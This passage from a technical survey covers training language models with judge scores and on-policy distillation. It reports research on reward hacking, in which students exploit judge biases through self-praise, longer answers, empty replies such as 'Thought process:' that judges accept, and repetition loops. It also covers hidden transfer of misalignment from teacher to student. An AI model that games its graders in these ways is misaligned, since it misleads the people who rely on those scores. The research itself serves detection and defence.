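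This result also weakens the evidence from studies that use a stronger judge as a check. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in their independent judge could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose. A fall in the independent judge's score is therefore good evidence of damage, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement, because the student may have learned to produce outputs that both judges overrate.

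Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how it will perform in training. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-weight reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as a 14-billion-weight judge that used rubrics without reasoning. They scored 89.3 and 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet students soon exploited the judge without reasoning in ways gpt-oss-120b could detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, also describes graders whose advantage from reasoning shrank or reversed once a student trained on their scores.

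### Biases that students learn to exploit

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see which ones a student would find. In each run, the judge gave a bonus for one feature: particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The student, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise took longer to emerge but did the most damage. Training with that bias lowered the student's score on a medical test from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without it raised the score to 47.4.

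A grader's preference for length spreads easily because a student can lengthen any answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that graders that rewarded long answers made students write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), RL on an imperfect reward made a legal model's answers 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, while its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. But longer answers can also be better. One of Yue and Vance's student models began answering in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became right.

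A judge's preference for whichever of two answers comes first is less dangerous in training, because the student can't control the order. If the developer randomises the order, this bias mostly adds noise.

Judges can also favor text from themselves or related models, and a student that has copied such a model's style inherits this advantage. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after this effect. It can arise when the model that wrote the student's training answers is the judge itself, a model from the same family, or an ancestor or descendant of the judge. The researchers trained separate copies of two students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the trained students' answers.

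The measure compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both judges in the pair. If GPT-4o gave its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50% and the inflation 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, inflation averaged 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends on the pair. The smallest students showed the most inflation, perhaps because they learn a teacher's format more easily than its substance. A developer who uses the same model to provide demonstrations, grade the student and run the final evaluation may therefore mistake stylistic resemblance for improvement.

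The crudest exploits are replies that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a student's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these as correct even though it had the reference answer. The researchers then gave several judges only the reply "Thought process:". On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted it 73% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 29%, OpenAI's o1 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. Other judges accepted a single colon or a blank space. These models are now old, but larger judges were often easier to fool than mid-sized ones, so size alone is not a reliable defence.

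### Right answers that a judge rejects

A judge can also harm the student by being too strict. In 814 runs with various graders, Yue and Vance trained students with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that students never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the confidence that judges needed to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

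A Llama student trained on a strict Qwen judge refused 98% of the questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before, none of which appeared in training. The 750 training questions included only twelve about former capitals that the student had answered correctly, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those twelve. The student refused 31% of the former-capital questions it had answered correctly before when all twelve were accepted, and 97% when all twelve were rejected. When prevented from saying "I don't know", students trained by strict judges still gave the right capital in at least 90% of the cases they had refused.

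The grader's accurate verdicts taught the student much less about new questions. Even training with a grader that had the answer key corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. Although a student can generalise a grader's tendency to favour or reject a whole category, it can't work out one fact from a verdict on another.

### Loss of variety

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can narrow what the student writes. In the optimal-student formula, a difference of $\delta$ between the rewards for two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If a judge gives one good method 0.9 and another 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.01, the ratio shifts toward the first by a factor of about 22,000. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid such small differences, but chance can still narrow the student's writing. A method that happens to succeed in early attempts becomes more likely, so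 the student tries it more often and training reinforces it further.

Wang's students became more consistent in this way. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-weight Qwen judge, the larger student's accuracy had risen by 23 points on randomly sampled answers, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely token, and the smaller gain could be chance. The student had mostly learned to more often give the answer it already favored. Training on the answer key had the same effect at that stage, so the judge's errors were not the cause.

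More consistent answers raise the success rate on a single attempt but can lower the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a student answers 60 of 100 problems correctly on 60% of attempts and the other 40 correctly on 20% of attempts, and its most common answer to each of those 40 is wrong. On average, it solves 44% of the problems on a single attempt and more than 99% at least once in twenty attempts. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it solves 60% however many times it tries.

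Whether this is a loss depends on how people use the model. A trained student can do in one attempt what previously took 32 samples and a vote, which Yue and Vance call a real saving. But a developer who samples many attempts and keeps the best needs the attempts to differ. RL needs this too, because the student learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. RL can also do more than make answers consistent. By step 150, training with the answer key had raised the accuracy of the larger student's most likely answers by 5.4 points.

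Variety is part of quality in open-ended writing, and a student can hack the reward by narrowing the range of its responses. In Yang and colleagues' standard runs, the students ended up writing similar, template-like responses that met generic criteria such as "well-organized" on every prompt.

### Defences and their limits

Reference answers prevent many errors. When Yue and Vance showed a judge the correct answers, the students it graded never refused to name a former capital they had known. Reference answers also help when a model writes rubrics. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), students scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark when the model writing the rubrics had reference answers, and 32.0 when it didn't. But Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted empty replies even with a reference answer. They largely solved this by adding 20,000 worthless opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to the 160,000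 examples used to train a judge.

Where a program can check the answers, as in Wang's answer-key runs, the developer can avoid a model judge's errors altogether.

A student can raise its rubric score while getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, frontier judges preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

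Yang and colleagues made rubrics harder to game by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single exploit always worked. This raised Sonnet's late-training score on science questions by up to 7 points, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

Having the judge write its reasons before its score may help more than rewriting the criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that several rounds of rubric edits failed to improve a judge of code quality beyond a certain level, but putting the reasons first raised its exact agreement with experts by 9.3 points, to 51.85%. The test had only 54 cases, so the gain amounts to five cases.

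Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yue and Vance's judges came from different companies but were unsure about the same answers, and students trained on a majority vote of five still refused 85% to 95% of the questions about former capitals that they had previously answered correctly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead trained a second model to criticise the student's mathematics for a weaker judge. This reduced reward hacking and raised peak accuracy, but the critic could also learn to fool the judge.

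A KL penalty limits how far a student can move toward an exploit, but it limits improvements in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not prevent reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and Yue and Vance's student models stopped using capital letters even with a KL penalty.

Early stopping can work if the developer knows when to stop, but the training judge's score doesn't show when because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require another judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the student learned the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities moved closer together. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the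 panel's score. Stopping there doesn't fix a bad rubric, because the panel used the same one.

Human audits can catch what automatic checks miss. By reading answers, Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies that two strong judges had rewarded. But an audit has to include the affected answers, and a small random sample could easily miss the refusals about former capitals because they barely changed the students' overall accuracy or abstention rate. An automated auditor can read more than a person can. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for reward hacking, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that it flagged all six affected runs.

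### When copying would be safer

SFT on a teacher's answers pulls the student toward text that the teacher writes. Training on the teacher's grades provides no such target text, so the student can end up writing things that neither model would have written before. SFT is therefore likely to be safer when the teacher answers well but grades poorly, nobody can check its grades, and the student has few other abilities to lose.

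Wang's smallest student comes close to this case. Its accuracy fell from 33% to 9% when it was trained with a judge that could solve 60.5% of the problems. Wang did not train the student on the judge's own solutions, but most of them would have been correct, so copying them would probably have done less damage.

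## Teacher scores on every token of the student's own answers

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher on the student's own text, so it doesn't fit the simple contrast between benign grading and harmful matching. It helps show whether the harm comes from matching or from training on text the student didn't write.

### From imitation learning to language models

The idea grew out of the work on compounding error. Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert then labels each situation the learner reached with what the expert would have done. The learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. As Song and Zheng explain, the possible extra error then grows more slowly with the number of decisions, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner copies the expert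 well in the situations it reaches. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.001, and each mistake adds at most 5 to the total error. The extra error is about 1,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 5, compared with a bound of 1,000 without DAgger.

GKD and MiniLLM applied this idea to language models. GKD compares the teacher's and student's next-token distributions at each position of the student's answer, while MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL over the whole answer, so each token's score also depends on the text it leads to. Thinking Machines published a simpler version in October 2025, and much of the later research builds on it.

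### How each token gets its score

In each training step, the student first writes answers to a batch of prompts. The teacher then reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given to every token the student chose. The score of token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $p$ the student. Finally, the training program treats each score as the advantage of that token and updates the student as in RL.

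Suppose the student writes 58 for 17 × 4. The student gave 58 a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, so its score is $\log(0.05/0.6)$, or −2.5, and training makes 58 less likely. Elsewhere, the student starts a useful check with a word. The student gave that word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, so its score is +1.4 and training makes it more likely.

The score averaged over every token the student might write at a position equals minus the reverse KL, so the average is never above zero and is zero only when the two models agree. If the only alternative to 58 were 68, and the student assigned 68 a probability of 0.4 and the teacher 0.95, then 68 would score +0.9 and the average would be 0.6 × (−2.5) + 0.4 × 0.9, or about −1.1.

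This method needs little new software. RL programs often already compute a KL penalty that keeps the student near its starting point, and Thinking Machines replaced the starting student with the teacher in that penalty. Running the teacher also takes little compute, because it scores the whole answer in one pass and generates no text. Training can use unfinished answers, since no score depends on the final result. But most closed models don't provide the probabilities that the method needs.

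The teacher may not penalise a wrong final answer. In an example from Thinking Machines, a puzzle asks how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher, which can solve the puzzle, gave bad scores to the tokens that began the misguided phrases but not to the answer, because the answer was easy to predict from the arithmetic before it. Similarly, a student that has written 340 and 58 as the numbers to add will predictably write 398 next, even if one of them is wrong. This works as long as the teacher penalises the earlier mistake, which is where the fault lies. If it doesn't, nothing else in the method detects that the answer is wrong.

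The Thinking Machines version also leaves out each token's effect on later scores. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) shows that this biases the update compared with minimising the KL of the whole answer, but makes it much less noisy. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the paper's upper bound on the variance grows as $T^2$ when each token gets only its own score, and as $T^4$ when it also gets the later ones. Thinking Machines tried counting later scores and saw no improvement.

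### Gains and costs

The best-known result comes from the Qwen3 Technical Report, which compares on-policy distillation with the RL run mentioned earlier, both starting from the same distilled student.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

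On-policy distillation produced the better student with a tenth of the computation. The comparison assumes that a strong teacher is already available, and a laboratory without one would first have to obtain it.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with their student that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%. They estimate that this took a ninth of the computation that further SFT would have needed, or a thirtieth if the computation the teacher would have used to write the extra SFT answers is included. Both ratios rely on the extrapolated figure of 2 million SFT prompts. The estimates assume a teacher with 32 billion weights, but the experiment used one with 8 billion, the same as the student, because the smaller teacher worked slightly better.

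A second experiment isolates the value of scoring every token. Thinking Machines trained a base model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps and used 50 to 100 times less computation. It came close to the teacher even when all 5,120 of its training answers were to a single mathematics prompt. Thinking Machines explain that RL spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, which a student can learn quickly once another model has found it. The reduction in computation therefore applies to the student, since the teacher still has to be trained with RL first.

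On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a student lost in earlier training. Thinking Machines used this method on the student it had trained on a mix of company documents and chat replies. The teacher was an earlier version of the student that had not been trained on the documents. After on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, the student's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. The student kept its new knowledge even though the teacher lacked it, probably because the chat prompts did not cover that knowledge.

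SFT on a model's own replies lowered its IFEval score. On-policy distillation avoids this because the formula for $r_t$ gives every token a score of zero when the teacher and student are identical, so the weights don't change.

The method can change a student's habits, such as how long its answers are, as well as its skills. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, the student used about 18,700 tokens per mathematics problem, while the teacher, the same model after RL, used about 6,200. Training only on the teacher's scores, with no reward for correct answers, cut the student's answers to between 5,500 and 6,700 tokens in most later batches. The student's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.5%, slightly above the teacher's 88.7%. These results come from a single run meant to test new software.

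### Teachers that help and teachers that don't

A higher-scoring teacher can still fail to improve the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tried two teachers for R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1. One was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further RL. The other was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model distilled from R1 that scored slightly higher than JustRL. The student closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL but gained nothing from the larger model.

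Li and colleagues propose two conditions for success. The first is that the teacher and student have compatible thinking patterns, which they measure by how many tokens at each position are among both models' 16 most likely. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in the successful run and hardly changed in the failed one. A base model also learned more from a teacher trained with RL from a larger base model than from an assistant model of similar ability, and its initial overlap with the RL-trained teacher was higher.

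The second condition is that the teacher has learned something the student's training did not include. R1-Distill-7B was trained on the same data as the student, so its higher score may only mean that it fitted the data better. The same model became a much more useful teacher after RL on mathematics.

A test of both conditions reversed the roles and used JustRL-1.5B as the student. When its teacher was its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained from RL. It fell to almost the same level when its teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which scored higher than the student. This second result is the clearest evidence that matching can do harm by itself, because neither a weaker teacher nor text written by another model can explain the decline. The two teachers preferred almost the same tokens on the student's own answers, so the student got nearly the same training signal from both.

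In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later found the same split among teachers, though with less extreme results. They trained three students with seven teacher pairings for 200 steps each. "KL removed" is the largest fall in measured reverse KL during training, and "gap closed" is the share of the initial accuracy difference that the student made up.

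| Student | Teacher | KL removed | Gain in points | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Same model after RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (mathematics) | Same model after RL | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
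| R1-Distill-1.5B (mathematics) | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (mathematics) | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |

Every student improved, so a stalled run wastes effort but doesn't necessarily harm the student. The largest gain in points came from a larger teacher, even though that run closed less than half the gap. For the same student, teachers trained with RL did best, which fits the second condition Li and colleagues proposed.

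The reason training stalls is still unclear. In the stalled runs that Lei Zhao and colleagues examined most closely, the gradients shrank early, while more than 60% of the KL remained. They prove that a student can recover a teacher whose weights are close enough to its own, which may explain why teachers made by training the student with RL succeed. Li and colleagues found that the failed teacher's scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as the successful teacher's did, so a difference in that ability doesn't explain the failure. They suspect that the failed teacher's scores for different tokens push the student's weights in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this directly.

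One proposed fix is to run SFT on the teacher's answers first. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers for a base model with 1.7 billion weights, and on-policy distillation then worked much better than it had without SFT. The benefit may come partly from the extra training, since the control student had no SFT at all. Lei Zhao and colleagues tried the same fix on two of their stalled pairings and found no benefit, with the students finishing at 40.2% and 22.6%, against 42.7% and 22.7% without SFT. Their students were already trained assistants or reasoning models, so they may have needed the SFT less than a base model does.

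Changing the prompts can also help. Li and colleagues got better results when they kept the same problems but worded them as in the teacher's RL training. Reusing the problems from that training helped too, but it made the student's distribution much more concentrated. They advise mixing in other problems so that the student keeps trying different approaches.

### Scores on text the teacher would not write

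DAgger relies on an expert that can give good advice in any state the learner reaches. But a language model teacher may have to score a muddled answer unlike anything it would have written, and its probabilities are then a poor guide.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) calls this prefix failure. After a mistake, the teacher's distribution splits between continuing from it and correcting it. In the example of 17 × 24, some of the probability would go to "so 398" and some to "wait". Reverse KL gives little weight to the correction, because it averages over what the student would write and the student rarely writes "wait" there. Under forward KL, the correction can dominate the loss. Researchers have therefore proposed limiting the largest terms under forward KL and amplifying the underweighted ones under reverse KL.

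The problem gets worse as answers get longer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was 2 points higher. The sample contained only very long answers, many of which may have gone badly wrong, so the decline could be milder in typical answers.

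Training on long answers can also become unstable. The student improved steadily when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, but with limits of 10,000 or 15,000, its overlap with the teacher collapsed late in training. The student's distribution first became erratic at the end of its answers, and the problem then spread toward the beginning. The simplest remedy is to train on shorter answers, but limits of 500 or 1,000 tokens slowed learning because they gave the student too few scores. Shortening answers also doesn't help when the student has to learn the later part of a long task.

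*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) measured whether the teacher prefers steps that help. The student continued 128 times from before and after each of 30,000 reasoning steps, and the change in its success rate measured the step's value. He and Li then replaced each step with one written by the teacher and repeated the measurement. In answers that had failed, the teacher's steps raised the success rate by 6.4 points on average, while the student's own steps lowered it by 2.1. In answers that had succeeded, the student's steps raised it by 3.2 points and the teacher's by only 0.7.

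Some of that contrast comes from selection, because successful answers are more likely to contain good steps. But selection doesn't explain why, in successful answers, the steps that the teacher scored higher were slightly less useful, with a correlation of −0.09. He and Li therefore use the teacher's scores only for failed answers and reward successful ones as RL does. They report that this method beat RL, on-policy distillation and existing combinations of the two on eight tests. It requires an answer key, so it can't replace a teacher on tasks where nobody can check the result.

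Scoring only the chosen token adds further problems. Fu and colleagues found that most tokens got negative scores, so the few with positive scores, including filler words, steer the student. Differences in how the models split text can also produce false penalties. In one case, the student wrote the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, but the teacher splits that marker differently and so gave the first token a very low probability.

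Their remedy compares the two models' probabilities for the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a mathematics teacher that averaged 56.0 on five tests. The student's average rose from 28.2 to 36.4 with ordinary token scores and to 41.7 with the new comparison. But just ignoring the problematic markers raised the ordinary method's result to 40.7, so most of the gain came from removing one technical fault. Li and colleagues saw no clear benefit from comparing more tokens when the teacher was descended from the student, where such faults should be rare.

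### Whether the score can be hacked

Thinking Machines describes reverse KL as "unhackable", in the sense that a low KL always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. A reward model's scores may have no upper limit, and a student can then keep raising them with ever stranger answers. Reverse KL has a minimum of zero, and a student that reaches zero in every context is an exact copy of the teacher, so its only faults are the teacher's.

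A student in training still has a nonzero KL from its teacher, and it can lower that KL in ways that make its answers worse. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) found that on-policy distillation taught a student to repeat itself. The share of its answers that contained loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One answer kept repeating "You are a helpful assistant", and another included "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Any language model that reads the same sentence many times in a row will predict it again. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and the teacher kept repeating in 93% of cases when it continued from the student's loops.

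A rough calculation shows how an answer stuck in a loop can score better than an ordinary one. Suppose the KL is normally 0.1 per token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens has a total of 100. Another answer is normal for 200 tokens, adds 10 to its total by starting an unlikely repetition, and then repeats for 20,000 tokens at 0.0004 each, the median that Yu and colleagues measured in one loop. Its total is 20 + 10 + 8, or 38. The useless answer looks closer to the teacher both in total and per token.

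The calculation doesn't fully explain why loops spread, because the common version of the method scores the first step into a loop badly and gives it no credit for the low KL that follows. Yu and colleagues conjecture that loops arise from the way the student's text affects the teacher's predictions. They do show that the teacher's scores offer almost no correction once a loop has begun. MiniLLM's students had also repeated phrases, although its objective does count later scores. The claim that reverse KL can't be hacked is therefore true only of a student that already matches the teacher everywhere, including at the points where loops begin.

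To fix this, Yu and colleagues train mainly where the models disagree. Their method, TIDE, first limits the penalty for tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, since the worst 1% of scores had supplied nearly half of the total gradient. It replaces a negative score $r$ with

$$2\left(e^{r/2}-1\right)$$

which turns the −2.5 in the earlier example into −1.4 and can never fall below −2. Second, it raises the probabilities of the teacher's favorite tokens directly, without waiting for the student to write them. For one base model with 1.7 billion weights, average accuracy in mathematics was 6.9% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 20.2% with TIDE, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

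This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that training only on tokens in both models' top 16 worked as well as training on all of the student's top 16. But they were choosing among tokens at the same position, whereas Yu and colleagues mostly chose among positions. Li and colleagues' student also already shared most of its likely tokens with a teacher derived from it, while Yu and colleagues' student rarely wrote the tokens it most needed to learn.

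### A model that teaches itself

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with the worked solution in its prompt. The student answers without the solution, and the teacher uses the solution to score the answer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, argue that following a given solution should be easier for a model than producing one, so the student doesn't need a stronger teacher.

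With Qwen3-1.7B, their method beat GRPO on three mathematics competitions after the same number of training steps. It used only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, while GRPO used up to 16,000. GRPO stalled because more than half of its batches soon had no differences in reward. The researchers also had to limit the influence of stylistic words, on which the two copies disagreed far more than on mathematical ones.

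A teacher reasons differently when its prompt includes the solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested R1-Distill-7B on 100 hard problems. Without the solution, the model got 30% right, wrote 13,054 tokens per answer and used 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution in the prompt, it got 98% right, wrote 1,873 tokens per answer and used 9 such words. A student that imitates these shorter answers learns to stop checking its work.

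Kim and colleagues first tested the effect with SFT. They trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided and another on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in front of it. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%. Both sets of answers were correct and came from the student's own weights, so the harm isn't limited to off-model text. Text from the same model can be just as unsuitable if the model wrote it using information the student won't have.

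Having the student write the answers did not solve the problem. On-policy self-distillation with the full solution lowered the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. In chemistry, however, the method quickly shortened answers and improved scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that cautious reasoning matters less when training covers a narrow range of tasks and the test resembles it, whereas new mathematics problems often require a student to detect its own mistakes.

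They propose telling the teacher less. When they removed the reasoning from the solution and left only the final write-up, the student's score on AIME 2024 still fell, but by less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, similarly ranks information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution. It considers error messages safer than a worked answer, and argues that variety survives when the teacher can still cover several lines of reasoning. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work in which the full solution harmed reasoning models more than the final answer alone did, and in which informed teachers penalised tokens that reopened a question. However, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports two settings in which the full solution helped and one in which it hurt.

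It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the solution. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested two leading methods, including the one from *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, on code, science, tool use and mathematics. The gains did not consistently carry over to new problems, and the paper attributes most of them to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. For example, a model that can answer with or without reasoning first might learn to reason in its direct answers too, which doesn't require a solution.

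Like self-distillation, ordinary on-policy distillation can reduce the variety of a student's answers. Fu and colleagues cite reports that it can make the student's distribution collapse onto a few options, as one would expect from reverse KL. A teacher that has the solution adds to this loss of variety, because its predictions already follow one route.

### The order of training

Developers usually begin with SFT on the teacher's answers and then continue with on-policy distillation, RL or both. SFT is often necessary because the later stages train only on what the student writes. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.0002, the token would score +8.4, but the student writes it only once in 5,000 attempts, so it adds just 0.0017 to the average signal. The earlier token, with a probability of 0.2 from the student and 0.8 from the teacher, adds 0.28. Yu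 and colleagues found that the tokens their student most lacked had a median probability of about 0.0002. SFT raises the probability of such a token every time it appears in the teacher's text. On-policy distillation can then help the student use it in the right places.

By the same reasoning, a developer can skip SFT when the student already sometimes writes what it needs to learn. The base model that caught up with its RL-trained copy in fewer than 10 steps did so without SFT, because RL had mostly made the copy more likely to write things that the base model already sometimes wrote. SFT makes more sense when a student lacks a whole way of reasoning or a body of facts, as with the company documents. SFT can also weaken the student's other abilities, so a developer has reason to use only as much as the next stage requires.

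After SFT, the choice between on-policy distillation and RL depends mainly on whether a suitable teacher exists. If one does, on-policy distillation takes far less compute, but it trains the student only to match that teacher. RL can take a student beyond any available teacher if there is a reliable way to check its answers. The two also work well together when RL first trains specialised models and on-policy distillation then transfers what they learned to a student.

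*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) cites several recent model reports that describe this kind of training. Qwen3's developers used on-policy distillation to pass skills from large models to small ones. Xiaomi's MiMo team used it to combine several specialised teachers in one student. GLM-5's developers used earlier versions of the model as teachers to keep later training from undoing what those versions had learned. Thinking Machines used the method the same way to restore instruction following. DeepSeek-V4's developers compared the models' full distributions instead of scoring only the chosen token. Yu and colleagues also list Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a model trained with the method.

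Zhang treats these reports as evidence of what companies do, and separates them from controlled experiments on whether it works. The companies changed many things at once, so the quality of the finished models is weak evidence about this one stage. Not all of them have settled on a teacher as the source of detailed feedback. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai moved from comparing whole answers in a group to a form of RL in which a separate model, the critic, estimates how much each token contributed to the reward. This method also gives the student a score for every token, but the score reflects progress on the task rather than resemblance to another model.

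## Traits and safeguards that pass, or fail to pass, to the student

A student trained to resemble its teacher can pick up traits that nobody intended to teach, even from text unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

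In one experiment on subliminal learning, a teacher model that favored owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. The student named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue number lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, kept 10,000 of the rest, and used SFT to train a student on them. The student never saw the instruction about cats. They then asked the student about its favorite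 animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each.

The original study found that harmful traits pass to the student in the same way as a love of cats. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning became misaligned too, meaning that they gave harmful or hostile answers.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step in the direction $v=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$, which lowers some loss $L$, such as the loss on text that praises owls. The student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. If the student's loss is the squared difference between the two models' logits, its step is proportional to $J^\top Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each logit on those inputs responds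 to each weight. The overlap between the two steps is then proportional to

$$v\cdot J^\top Jv=\|Jv\|^2\ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction. To a first approximation, the student's loss on the owl text falls or stays the same, whatever the inputs were about.

A toy network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. The first weight sets the network's preference for owls, and its answer to a number prompt is the first weight plus twice the second. Owl training raises the teacher's first weight by 1, which also raises its answer by 1. When a student that starts from the same network takes one step toward the teacher's answer at a learning rate of 0.1, its first weight rises by 0.1 and its second by 0.2. Gradient descent moves every weight that affects the output, so the student's preference for owls grows slightly, even though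 changing the second weight alone could have matched the teacher's answer. If the student's answer were instead twice the second weight minus the first, a step to close the same gap would lower its first weight by 0.1 and weaken its preference for owls.

The theorem covers only one small training step by each model, whereas real training takes many. A teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, as in the experiments by Nief and colleagues, takes no training step. The theorem also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly and that nobody has filtered them, while the number experiments use filtered samples of text. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it doesn't predict that the student's fondness for owls would jump from 12% to 60%.

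### Transfer between different models

In the original study, number sequences passed on traits mostly when teacher and student had the same base model. Later experiments found exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers released versions that differ in only one or two respects. For each kind of teacher-student pairing, they trained many students on numbers from animal-loving teachers and many controls on numbers from ordinary teachers. The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control, and how much those students typically exceeded their own matched controls.

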